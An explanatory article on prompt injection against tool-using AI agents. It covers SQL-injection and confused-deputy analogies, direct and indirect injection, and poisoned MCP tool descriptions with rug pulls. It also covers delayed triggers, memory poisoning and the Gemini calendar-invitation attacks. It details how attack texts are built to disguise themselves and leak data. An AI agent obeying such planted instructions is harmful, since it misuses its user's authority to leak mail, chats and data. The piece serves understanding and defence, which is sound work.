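# Prompt injection against AI agents that use tools

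## How an AI agent reads, decides and acts

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, an AI system that reads text and writes a continuation of it. The attacker plants words in something the model will read, and the model treats them as an instruction from someone with the authority to give it. For instance, a stranger's email might contain an order to forward other emails, and an assistant that was only meant to summarise the message forwards them. Programmers noticed the problem in 2022 in simple text services, where the usual damage was an embarrassing reply. It became more serious as developers gave models access to inboxes, files and company systems. According to *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026), a successful attack can now leak confidential data, change files,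 run commands on the victim's machine and send email the victim never approved.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on the results. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads an inbox or sends an email. Knowing how the loop normally runs makes it easier to see where an attack enters.

### The loop

Suppose Alice has an assistant of this sort. It can read her inbox and calendar, send email in her name, and create or change events. On Monday she asks it to put lunch with Bob in her calendar, at the time he suggested.

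The language model inside the assistant can only write text, so it cannot open an inbox itself. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, describes how that text turns into action. A message near the start of the conversation lists the available tools, what each one does and how to call it. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. The application, the ordinary software around the model, then runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation as a new message. It runs the model again on the whole conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn. Many developers connect the tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

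Alice's lunch takes nine messages.

| Step | What the new message contains | Label | Who wrote the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant's duties and a list of its tools | developer | The company behind the assistant |
| 2 | The request to book lunch with Bob at the time he suggested | user | Alice |
| 3 | A call to the inbox tool for recent mail from Bob | assistant | The model |
| 4 | Bob's email, which proposes Thursday at 12.30 | tool | Bob |
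| 5 | A call to the calendar tool for Thursday's events | assistant | The model |
| 6 | Thursday's events: one meeting, from 10 to 11 | tool | Whoever created the event |
| 7 | A call to create an event, "Lunch with Bob", on Thursday at 12.30 | assistant | The model |
| 8 | Confirmation of the new event | tool | The calendar software |
| 9 | A short reply to Alice, which ends the turn | assistant | The model |

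The model produced the call in step 5 because it was a sensible thing to do next, given the text so far. The company behind the assistant had written no rule that a calendar check comes before a booking. If Thursday had been full, the model's next message would probably have been a question to Alice. This flexibility is the reason people build agents, but it also means that each action depends on whatever text has just come in.

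The time, Thursday at 12.30, also came from Bob's email rather than from Alice. An assistant that let nothing in an email affect its actions would be safe from Bob, but it would also be useless to Alice. She wants it to take facts from Bob's email and instructions only from her, but ordinary English does not keep the two apart. For example, "Thursday at 12.30 works, so book it if you're free" contains both a fact and an instruction.

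A wrong call does more harm with some tools than with others. Alice can move the lunch if it is booked for the wrong day, but she cannot unsend an email. OpenAI gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and says the model should take extra care with them.

### One stream of text, divided by labels

The context is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next step. At step 7, it contains everything in the first six rows of the table: the company's description of the job, Alice's request, the model's own earlier calls, Bob's email and the calendar. Software splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them to the model as one long sequence, which has a maximum length. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds that length, the application drops part of the history, giving priority to the newest and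 most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts remain.

Role labels divide the stream, and OpenAI uses five of them. "System" marks messages from OpenAI, "developer" marks messages from whoever built the application, and "user" marks input from the person using it. "Assistant" marks what the model writes, and "tool" marks what a program returns. Some models also write a hidden message, called a chain of thought, in which they reason through the problem before answering. It guides what the model does next, but users see at most a summary.

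The application sets these labels, not the model, so Bob cannot turn his email into a message from Alice by signing it "Alice". But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and careless software can let an outsider forge one. According to the documentation of OpenClaw, an agent product, this happens with some self-hosted models when a string in an email or web page looks like a label's marker and is converted into the real one. The outsider's text then appears to begin a new system or assistant message. OpenClaw strips such look-alikes before the text reaches the model.

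Forgery of that kind is a bug that can be fixed, but no filter can change the fact that the labels record the channel a text came through and not who wrote it. Bob's email has the tool label because a tool fetched it, and a reminder that Alice wrote in her own calendar would have the same label. The user label is even less specific, since OpenAI also lets it serve as a "catch-all" for other material that the model is meant to see. If Alice pastes a web page into her request, a stranger's words get the user label too. Developers can even submit "assistant" messages that the model never wrote.

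### The intended order of authority

Labels matter because model makers want models to give them different weight. The parties whose instructions an agent should follow are its principals. Alice's assistant has three: the maker of the model, the company that built the assistant, and Alice. OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions in what it calls a chain of command, from the top down:

1. Root: fixed rules in the Model Spec, which no message can override.
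2. System: OpenAI's rules for particular settings, which may vary with the product or the user's age.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults, on style for instance, that give way to hints in the conversation.
6. No authority: the model's own messages, tool results, quoted text, images and attached files.

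To apply the ranking, the model should first gather every candidate instruction from the Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It should then discard any candidate that conflicts with a higher-ranked one, that a later message of the same rank has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. The model should treat Bob's email as information rather than a candidate instruction, even if it is phrased as a command. OpenAI advises developers who have to put outside text into their own messages to use a special block for untrusted text or, failing that, a structured data format. Without either, it can be extremely difficult for the model to tell the outside text from the developer's instructions.

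A large exception is that principals can delegate their authority. If Alice writes "do whatever Bob asks in his last email", Bob's requests carry some of her authority. Delegation can also be implicit. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the instruction files in the project, though those files reach the model as tool results. OpenAI leaves such cases to the model's judgement. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious harm, the model should ask the user. In other cases it should make its best guess and clearly flag the assumption. Tool results therefore have the lowest rank only by default, and whether that default applies to a given sentence depends on what the model thinks Alice meant.

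OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Two of the differences he lists concern agents. Manipulation by third parties now has its own heading among the sources of risk, whereas the 2025 text listed it under misaligned goals. The rule that a model should control the side effects of its actions has moved from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it.

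All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out to businesses that build agents on them. Models sometimes obey even the lowest-ranking text, and prompt injection depends on that failure.

### SQL injection and the naming of prompt injection

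Programmers had met the mixing of commands and data before, in databases. SQL is the language in which most of them write database queries. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gives the standard example of a query that looks up a user by name. The careless way to write it is to glue whatever the visitor typed into a fixed command:

`"select * from users where username = '" + username + "'"`

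In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field meant for looking up a name. The attacker's text begins with a quotation mark, which closes the name early, and continues with a second command, such as one that deletes the whole table of users. The database receives the lookup and the attacker's text as a single string, and because the added text is a valid SQL command, the database runs it.

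The remedy is the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder, `select * from users where username = ?`, and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database driver, the software that passes queries to the database, ensures that this text can only be a value. The database then looks up the attacker's string as a username and finds no match. This method doesn't need to recognise an attack, because no string put in the placeholder can become part of the command.

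Early applications of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, combined the developer's instructions with whatever the customer typed. A translation service, for example, could join an instruction to translate with the customer's text. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which the customer's text told GPT-3 to ignore the translation instruction and print a set phrase instead, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's instruction that the text might contain tricks and that the model must translate it regardless, but GPT-3 still printed the phrase.

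Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote about the examples on 12 September and proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection. Within days, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot became the first public victim. The bot used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to repeat its own instructions and threaten the president. These were direct injections, in which the attacker types into the service's own input. Agents introduced indirect injections, in which the attacker places instructions in content the agent retrieves.

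Neither man was first. Willison (2025) later credited the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had asked on 13 May 2022 whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* says the company had found the flaw ten days earlier and reported it privately to OpenAI.

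Willison hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection, in the form of a version of GPT-3 that took the instruction through one input and the data through another. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that such a model already existed, and that injected instructions in its data input still worked. Separate inputs achieve little if the model does not treat their contents differently. Four days after proposing the name "prompt injection", Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" By April 2023 he had added a note to his original post saying that an equivalent of the parameterised query was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

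### The confused deputy

SQL injection shows how data can end up as a command. A stranger would want to command Alice's assistant in particular because it can open her inbox and the stranger cannot. Computer security has long called a program that can be tricked into misusing such access a "confused deputy". The name comes from a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run.

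*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also stored statistics on its own use in its home directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging output to it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the output overwrote the billing records.

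Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds them all inadequate. The compiler could block output to its home directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to put files there. It could block writes to the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler every time a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler acting on authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, with no way to indicate which one it is using for a given file. Tymshare tried adding a command that let a program switch from one authority to the other, but some applications needed more than two.

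Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and the compiler would never have to work out whose authority applied.

Kashyap and colleagues compare indirect prompt injection to the confused deputy, and the comparison fits closely. Alice's assistant has her authority over her mail and calendar, and it reads text from anyone who has her address. When it calls the email tool, the call need not show whether it was prompted by Alice's request or by a sentence in Bob's message. The assistant is more vulnerable than Tymshare's compiler in one respect, because it can mistake data for an order and use Alice's authority to carry it out, while the compiler only ever treated the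 file name as a file name.

Hardy also remarks that the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when somebody gave the compiler its licence, although nobody had changed the code. A new tool can make an agent unsafe in the same way. If Alice's assistant can only summarise her mail, a planted instruction might produce a bad summary. Once the same model can also send email, that instruction can cause it to send her mail to a stranger.

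## Direct and indirect injection

A direct injection reaches the model through the user's input channel, as when Twitter users took over the recruitment startup's bot. An indirect injection reaches it through content that the agent retrieves, such as an email or a web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced and named indirect injection. The two kinds usually have different victims.

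### When the user is the attacker

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent on its public website. The developer message tells the agent to look up orders, answer questions about them and refund up to £20 without approval. A customer, Carl, types a message that looks like a notice from the shop's management raising the limit to £500, and then asks for £400. If the agent mistakes his message for the developer's and pays, Carl has carried out a direct injection. He is one of the agent's principals and may ask for a refund, but he has no right to change the limit.

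The shop loses £400. A different message might have made the agent print its confidential instructions. If its order tool can open any order, Carl might also get other customers' addresses. The support agent is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. How much harm a direct injection can do depends on what the agent can access that the person typing cannot. Alice's private assistant can access little that she can't, since she can already read her own mail. If she tricks it into ignoring its developer's rules, the developer may object, but she gains no access to a stranger's inbox.

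### Injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce output that its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a dangerous drug. Greshake and colleagues describe the usual methods, in which the user invents a scenario where the model has no restrictions, or a "developer mode" that supposedly gives access to its uncensored answers.

Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. His definitions appear in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. Willison does not count an attack as prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text are joined. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Sander Schulhoff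 says an online discussion involving Goodside, Willison and Greshake changed his mind about the terms.

Someone attempting a jailbreak doesn't need to claim anyone else's authority. The user asks for the drug recipe as a user, and the model should refuse because of what the request contains. Carl's refund request and a planted order to forward Alice's mail are wrong only because of who wrote them, since shop managers approve £400 refunds and Alice forwards mail all the time. A model could therefore refuse every dangerous question and still be open to injection, because a request to forward a message contains nothing dangerous. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends viewing injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

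One message can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. A user might forge a notice from the model's maker, claiming authority the user does not have, to switch off the model's safety rules and get forbidden output. An attacker can also plant jailbreak text in a web page, hoping that an agent will read it and do something it would normally refuse.

### Why an outsider needs no access

Until 2023, researchers generally assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. By then Microsoft had put GPT-4 into Bing's search chat, and developers were connecting ChatGPT to other services through plugins. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that these systems fetch text written by strangers and pass it to the model, so the strangers can influence the model remotely. For instance, a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser let Bing Chat read the page the user had open. Greshake and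 colleagues found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them.

The attacker needs no account, password or view of the conversation, because the agent brings the text in. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic attacker as one who cannot change the user's request, the system prompt or the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). The attacker also does not know what the user asked for, which defences are running or what the agent replied. The attacker therefore writes text that might work whatever the task is, and then waits. An email planted in March can take effect in May, when Alice asks for a summary of her old mail.

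Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, in which the attacker publishes a malicious prompt and waits for an agent to retrieve it, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends it to a target. A passive attacker can use search-engine optimisation to make retrieval more likely. Most earlier attacks on machine-learning systems required optimisation algorithms, but prompt injection mainly requires the ability to write. The attacker may not have to plan the details. When told to support a false claim, for example, Bing Chat sometimes ran further searches for evidence.

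Greshake and colleagues tried their attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built themselves. The demonstrations were qualitative, so they show that such attacks were possible in early 2023 but not how often they worked. Carl attacked the shop through its own agent, but an indirect injection typically harms the user, who has asked for something ordinary.

### The formal statement

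He and colleagues describe an agent's run as a series of actions and observations. An action is what the model writes at one step, including any tool calls, and an observation is what the tools return. Let T be the user task, A₁ the first action and O₁ the first observation. The model then chooses its second action as follows:

`A₂ ~ π( · | T, A₁, O₁ )`

π is the agent's policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given the context. The symbol ~ means that the model draws its action according to those probabilities. In Alice's case, T is her request to book lunch, A₁ is the call that fetches Bob's recent mail, O₁ is Bob's email, and A₂ is the call that checks Thursday's events.

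Now suppose someone has taken over Bob's email account and added an instruction to his message. The tool returns a tampered observation, O₁′, and the model draws its next action from a different set of probabilities:

`A₂′ ~ π( · | T, A₁, O₁′ )`

The injected task might be to send Alice's mail to a stranger, and A₂′ might be the first tool call in carrying it out. The attack succeeds if the whole run passes a test for the injected task, such as containing a send call with the stranger's address. Attackers can tamper with any observation in the run, or several.

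The policy π and the user task are the same in both lines. The attacker has changed one input but not the model. Because the model samples its actions at random, the same planted text may work on one run and fail on the next, so researchers report success as a rate. The test applies to the agent's actions rather than the text it read, so an email full of commands is a failed attack if the agent ignores them.

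Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, state this more briefly, using a question about the day's appointments as the user task. One tampered result produces a manipulated tool call. The result of that call also enters the context, so one bad step can corrupt later steps and the final answer.

The equations alone cannot distinguish an attack from ordinary use. If Bob changes his mind and proposes Friday, O₁ changes and A₂ changes with it, as Alice would want. He et al. therefore examine the reason for the action. In a normal run, the user's request is the reason for the tool call, and the observation supplies facts such as the day and time. In an injection, the observation also supplies the reason for the call.

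### Extra calls and altered data

An extra-call attack makes the agent use a tool that the user's task does not need. For example, Alice asks her assistant for a summary of today's mail, and a planted instruction makes it also forward her bank statement to a stranger. The summary requires only the inbox tool, not the tool that sends mail.

In an altered-data attack, the agent makes the tool call the user wanted but puts the attacker's data in it. Alice asks the assistant to create the lunch event and invite Bob, and a planted instruction gets it to add a stranger to the guest list or copy her private notes into the description that guests can read. He et al. call the two types control-flow and data-flow attacks, and consider altered data harder to defend against. Removing every tool the task doesn't need would stop the assistant from forwarding the bank statement, but it wouldn't stop this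 attack, because creating Alice's lunch event requires the calendar tool.

The same injected task can be of either type, depending on what the user asked for. If Alice asked for a summary, the agent has to make an extra tool call to email a stranger, but if she asked it to send an email, the attacker only has to change the address.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested an altered-data attack on five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models. Each model had to prepare a product offer for an invented customer whose age, gender, income bracket and occupation it could see. An untrusted memo, written like a launch checklist or an audit requirement, presented those details as a necessary part of the tool call. A trusted policy restricted their use in 90 of the 120 sessions, and the models broke it in 40 of those. When a model leaked details, it copied an average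 of 3.25 of the four. The researchers put the policy, customer profile and memo into a single labelled prompt and captured the calls on their own machine. The experiment therefore measures what models write into a call, but does not demonstrate data theft from a working product.

Some injected tasks need no tool call. For example, planted text can make a summary omit an awkward paragraph or make an AI reviewer praise a weak paper. He et al. exclude such cases because their defence checks tool calls. Greshake et al. treat them as a serious threat, since people tend to believe a confidently worded summary and may never open the original.

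### The channels

| Channel | Who can write there | How the text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish a page or a post | The agent searches the web or opens the page |
| Email and chat messages | Anyone who has the user's address or number | The agent reads the inbox |
| Documents, images and code | Whoever wrote or edited the file | The agent opens the file to work on it |
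| Records in other systems | Whoever filled in the record | A lookup returns the record as a tool result |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the server that offers the tool | The application lists the available tools |
| Stored memory | The agent, after reading planted text elsewhere | The application adds saved notes to a later conversation |

Many of the known incidents came through email and calendar invitations, and an agent that takes messages from other agents can also receive injections that way. Content from the sources in the first four rows reaches the model as tool results, often with more text than the task requires. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent that needs one email address looks up the contact and also receives a phone number, a postal address, a description and a comments field. An attacker can plant an instruction in free-text fields like the last two.

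### Poisoned tool descriptions

The company behind Alice's assistant wrote the descriptions of its tools. But MCP also lets people connect servers run by strangers, and each server supplies its own tool descriptions. A stranger's text can then be in the context before the user asks for anything, in the part that normally explains how the model's tools work.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named the practice of hiding malicious instructions in a tool's description "tool poisoning" and classed it as a specialised form of indirect injection. The company, which develops security software for agents, built a tool that appeared to add two numbers. Its description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents as an extra argument. Cursor, a popular coding agent, followed the instructions and sent the company's test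 server a private key for logging in to other machines. Cursor asked for confirmation, but the confirmation box did not show the full argument, so the key was not visible.

A few days later, the company applied the method to a messaging service. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), dated 7 April, describes an agent with connections to two servers. One is a trusted server that can read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and the other belongs to the attacker. The attack runs as follows:

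1. The attacker's server offers a tool that returns a random fact of the day. Its description is harmless, and the user approves it.
2. The next time the server starts, it replaces the description with a malicious one. The application does not tell the user about the change. Invariant Labs calls this kind of switch a "rug pull".
3. The new description is about WhatsApp. It tells the model to send every outgoing message to a different number and to include the user's recent chats, and it gives an invented technical reason for doing so.
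4. The user asks the agent to send someone a short greeting. The agent calls the trusted WhatsApp tool, but with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chat history in the body.
5. Cursor asks the user to confirm. The box shows a bare phone number and the greeting. The chat history is also there, but the user would have to scroll a long way to the right to see it.

The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool. The attacker's server supplied only a description, so isolating it from the rest of the computer would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the message was sent from the user's own account. This is an altered-data attack, as defined above, because the user wanted to send a message and the agent sent one. Asking a human to approve each call is supposed to catch such errors, but here the human could not easily see what was wrong.

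On 9 April, Invariant Labs added an experiment without a malicious server. The attacker sent the target a WhatsApp message, which the agent read while listing recent chats. The original attack text did not work there, so the company had to begin the message with characters that imitated the end of a chat record, making the rest appear to be outside it. The agent then leaked the user's contacts. Invariant Labs compared this change to the way early SQL injections had to fit the surrounding query.

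Invariant Labs found the message slightly harder to exploit than the tool description. It suggested that models may have learned in training to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, and that results are also less prominent in the context, but it tested neither explanation. OpenAI's ranking, which gives tool results no authority by default, would fit the first explanation. Both experiments are demonstrations on a single product, without success rates.

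A poisoned description can also delay the attack until a trigger appears. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the description contains an instruction to send the attacker the whole conversation once the user types an ordinary phrase, such as "thank you". People tend to thank an assistant after it has finished, when the conversation contains the most information. The trigger can also be a type of data, such as a password-like key or the name of an internal project.

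*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the same channel for an extra-call attack. The attacker's server offers a logging tool, and a poisoned description tells the agent to call it after finishing the user's task. The call is meant to record the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, the server's response and the agent's answer. The attack worked in more than 60% of runs for each of 18 combinations of model and server, although all four models dated from 2025 or earlier. In 16 of the combinations, the share of user tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points. A user who checked only whether the task was done would usually have had no reason to suspect an attack, though the extra call might still appear in the interface.

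### What attack texts have in common

The injected task is usually unrelated to the user's request, so the attack text has to give the model a reason to carry it out. The oldest type of attack tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Another makes the user's task seem complete, for instance by supplying a made-up answer, so that the injected task looks like a new request. A third presents the injected task as an important message from the user or another authority.

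Other texts present the injected task as a step in an existing procedure, such as an audit or a compliance check, and never tell the model to ignore anything. A study by He and colleagues found that many defences stopped the "disregard" family almost completely but gave limited protection against texts that looked like routine work. The defences had learned to detect the usual wording of attacks, which these texts did not use.

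Hu and colleagues divide their attack text into four parts: when to act, which tool to use, a reason for using it, and a statement that the step is required. Text that only named the tool rarely worked.

Attackers can also conceal any of these injections. Greshake and colleagues describe hiding instructions in invisible text, encoded text and images. They also describe two-stage attacks, in which a short instruction tells the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. A filter that inspects only the first page would miss most of the attack.

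### Hard cases

Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a website adds a command to any text that a visitor copies from it. The visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT with a question, without noticing the command. This is a direct injection by channel, because the command arrives under the user label. But the attacker is absent and the user is the victim, as in an indirect injection, and Greshake and colleagues list it as a delivery method for indirect injection. OpenAI's rule that quoted text has no authority would cover the case if the model could tell where the quotation began, but people who paste in a hurry seldom mark it.

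**A link that fills in the prompt.** Suppose Alice clicks a link that opens her assistant with a request already typed in and sent. This is also direct injection by channel, because the request arrives as a user message, although a stranger wrote it and Alice may not have read it. The model has little to distinguish it from a normal message. The application is better placed to help because it can detect that the text came from a link. It could show Alice the text and wait for her to press "send".

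*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports Manifold Security's finding that any other browser extension could forge the click that starts one of the nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. A forged click could make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, and Claude would do so silently if the user had switched on a mode called "Act without asking". The attack misuses the user's authority but isn't prompt injection, because the attacker writes nothing for the model to read. The remedy is for the software to check that the click is real, since even a model that spotted every planted instruction would have been exposed.

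Many assistants save notes about their users and add them to later conversations, so an injected instruction can take effect well after the assistant reads it. For example, Alice's assistant reads a web page with a planted instruction to remember that an attacker's address should receive a copy of every invoice, and it saves the note. A week later, Alice asks it to send an invoice to a client, and it also sends a copy to that address.

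This began as an indirect injection through a web page, but the formal statement has to cover two conversations to capture it. On Monday, the tampered observation leads to one extra call, which saves the note. The following week, the attacker's instruction is already in the context before the agent acts, and the damage happens inside a call that Alice requested. A test of Monday's conversation alone would show a harmless-looking note about invoices. The assistant may also have rephrased the instruction when saving it, in which case the note no longer resembles an attack and contains no sign that it came from the web page.

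Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, explains why it is hard to detect an attack that plants an instruction in an agent's memory in one session and has the agent act on it in another. Planting the instruction looks like a normal write to memory, acting on it looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. Someone would have to audit the memory across sessions. Chu found no benchmark that tests such attacks among the 116 papers in the survey. Greshake and colleagues had raised the possibility in 2023, when they noticed that a ChatGPT plugin could save whole conversations, including any documents the model had retrieved. Invicti (2026) reports that in August 2026 OWASP, a foundation that publishes a widely used list of security risks, extended its entry on prompt injection to cover memory.

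Suppose Alice asks the assistant to complete the to-do list in a shared file, and a stranger who can edit the file adds an item. He et al. do not try to defend against this case. Alice authorised the assistant to follow the instructions in the file, so the stranger does not need to trick the model.

Most delegation is narrower. He and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a web page and email one person if the page is in English and another if it is not. The user has allowed whoever controls the page to choose between those two recipients by changing its language. If the page gets the agent to write to a third person, that is an injection, because whoever controls the page has used authority that the user never gave them.

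## Attacks through calendars and email

Strangers can easily send text to a person's calendar or inbox, and people use AI assistants to read both. In 2025 researchers showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's assistant act against its user, and that an email could make Microsoft's assistant leak company data. By October 2026 criminals were adding instructions for AI assistants to ordinary fraud emails, although it is not clear whether any assistant followed them.

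### An invitation to a Gemini user

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistant in its web and phone versions and through Google Assistant. They tested the live product using their own accounts. They assumed an attacker who knows the victim's email address and can send a calendar invitation, an email or a shared file, but has no special hardware or expertise in machine learning.

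Gemini splits its work between several agents. An orchestrator talks to the user, plans the task and hands parts of it to sub-agents for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Home and other services. Google Home controls connected household devices. The attack that opened the windows in a flat went as follows:

1. The attacker sends the victim a meeting invitation with the injection in its title. The title begins with text that imitates the end of a list of events, and it finishes with text that imitates the start of a user's message.
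2. Google Calendar adds the event. On its most permissive setting, it accepts invitations from anyone.
3. The victim asks Gemini about the week's meetings.
4. The orchestrator starts the calendar sub-agent, which fetches the events and returns them, titles included. The attacker's text is now in the orchestrator's context.
5. That text contains an instruction to wait until the user types "thanks" or something similar, and then to open the window through Google Home.
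6. The victim thanks Gemini for reading out the meetings. The orchestrator starts the Google Home sub-agent, and the window opens.

Google had tried to stop one sub-agent from triggering another. Each sub-agent has a private context and returns only its output, and only the orchestrator can start a sub-agent. The attack breaks none of these rules. The calendar sub-agent returns a list of events, as it should, and a turn later the orchestrator starts Google Home, as it is allowed to. Private contexts didn't help because the attacker's text was in the list of events that the calendar sub-agent was supposed to return.

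The delay also hides the connection from the victim, because the window opens after a polite reply that doesn't look like a command. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had already used a delayed tool call to write to Gemini's long-term memory.

Nassi and colleagues list 14 threats of this kind. The table gives the risk level they assigned to each and the level they thought would remain if Gemini had the defences they recommend.

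| Outcome | What Gemini uses | Risk | Risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming the user's video over Zoom | Zoom app | Critical | Medium |
| Opening the windows | Google Home | Critical | Medium |
| Leaking emails | Web browser | Critical | Medium |
| A worm that spreads by email | Web browser | Critical | Medium |
| Leaking details of meetings | Web browser | Very high | Medium |
| Phishing for passwords or card numbers | Its own reply | Very high | Medium |
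| Abusing the user | Its own reply | High | Low |
| Switching on the boiler | Google Home | High | Low |
| Switching the lights on or off | Google Home | High | Low |
| Finding the user's location | Web browser | High | Low |
| Promoting an investment | Its own reply | Medium | Very low |
| Deleting or adding events | Google Calendar | Medium | Very low |
| Downloading a file to the phone | Web browser | Medium | Very low |
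| Spreading disinformation | Long-term memory | Low | Very low |

Three of the 14 threats are supported by arguments rather than new experiments. The researchers infer the phishing threat from the investment link they got Gemini to recommend, since a link to a fake login page would work the same way. They rely on Rehberger's work to support the disinformation threat. They also propose a worm, in which an attacker who can steal a user's contacts could send each of them the same malicious email.

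Deleting an event was the simplest of the attacks on tools, because Gemini was already using the calendar. The victim asked for the week's events, and Gemini later deleted one at random. The attacks on the phone went further because Gemini can launch other apps on Android. An instruction in a calendar title could make Gemini open a Zoom link and show the user's camera feed in the attacker's meeting. It could also make Gemini open a web page, which revealed the phone's IP address and therefore its rough location.

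The attack that leaked meeting titles used two calendar invitations. The first made Gemini add a web address ending in the titles of the day's events to its answers about the calendar. The second made Gemini open that address when the user said thanks. The attacker's server recorded the request, which contained six meeting titles. A similar attack through the subject line of an email leaked the subject of another email. That demonstration leaked only one subject line, so the "critical" rating for this threat reflects what an attacker might do with the method.

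### What the 73% figure measures

Nassi and colleagues assigned the risk levels using a method they adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated each threat's likelihood and its impact, which is the worst of four ratings for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. Opening the windows counts as critical because of its privacy rating, since someone could photograph the user at home. Its safety rating is one level lower and reflects the chance that a burglar could climb in.

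The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is best for the attacker. Most of the attacks need a laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), no particular moment (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common request from the user (2):

`(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5`

Anything from 2.4 upwards is "very likely", and a grid then combines likelihood and impact into a level of risk. The researchers conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their own list puts ten of the 14 at those levels, which is 71%. They may have counted the Zoom attack twice because it worked through both an invitation and an email, which would give 11 of 15, or 73%.

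The 73% figure is a share of the threats the researchers chose to analyse, not the share of attacks that succeed. "Very likely" describes how easy an attack is to attempt, and none of the six scores reflects how often Gemini followed the injected instructions. The evidence that it followed them at all is a set of filmed demonstrations, without an attack success rate. Still, the high ratings don't depend on small differences in scoring. If any one score were a point lower, the average would be 2.33 and the attack would be rated "likely", but the same ten threats would still be rated high or worse.

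The reassessment is more fragile. Nassi and colleagues assumed that Gemini had five defences: strict separation between agents, checks on what goes into and comes out of them, a limit on chains of tool calls, user confirmation of actions that involve outside data, and a comparison of what the assistant would do with and without that data. They judged that an attacker would then need expertise in AI (1), a cluster of specialised processors (1), detailed knowledge of the defences (0) and several months of preparation (0). The other two scores stayed the same:

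`(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17`

On the grid, anything from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely", which brings all 14 threats down to medium or below. If the preparation took less than a month, its score would be 1 and the average 1.33, and six threats, including the windows and the Zoom call, would be high again. The researchers estimated these scores for defences they had proposed, and did not repeat the attacks against the defences Google installed.

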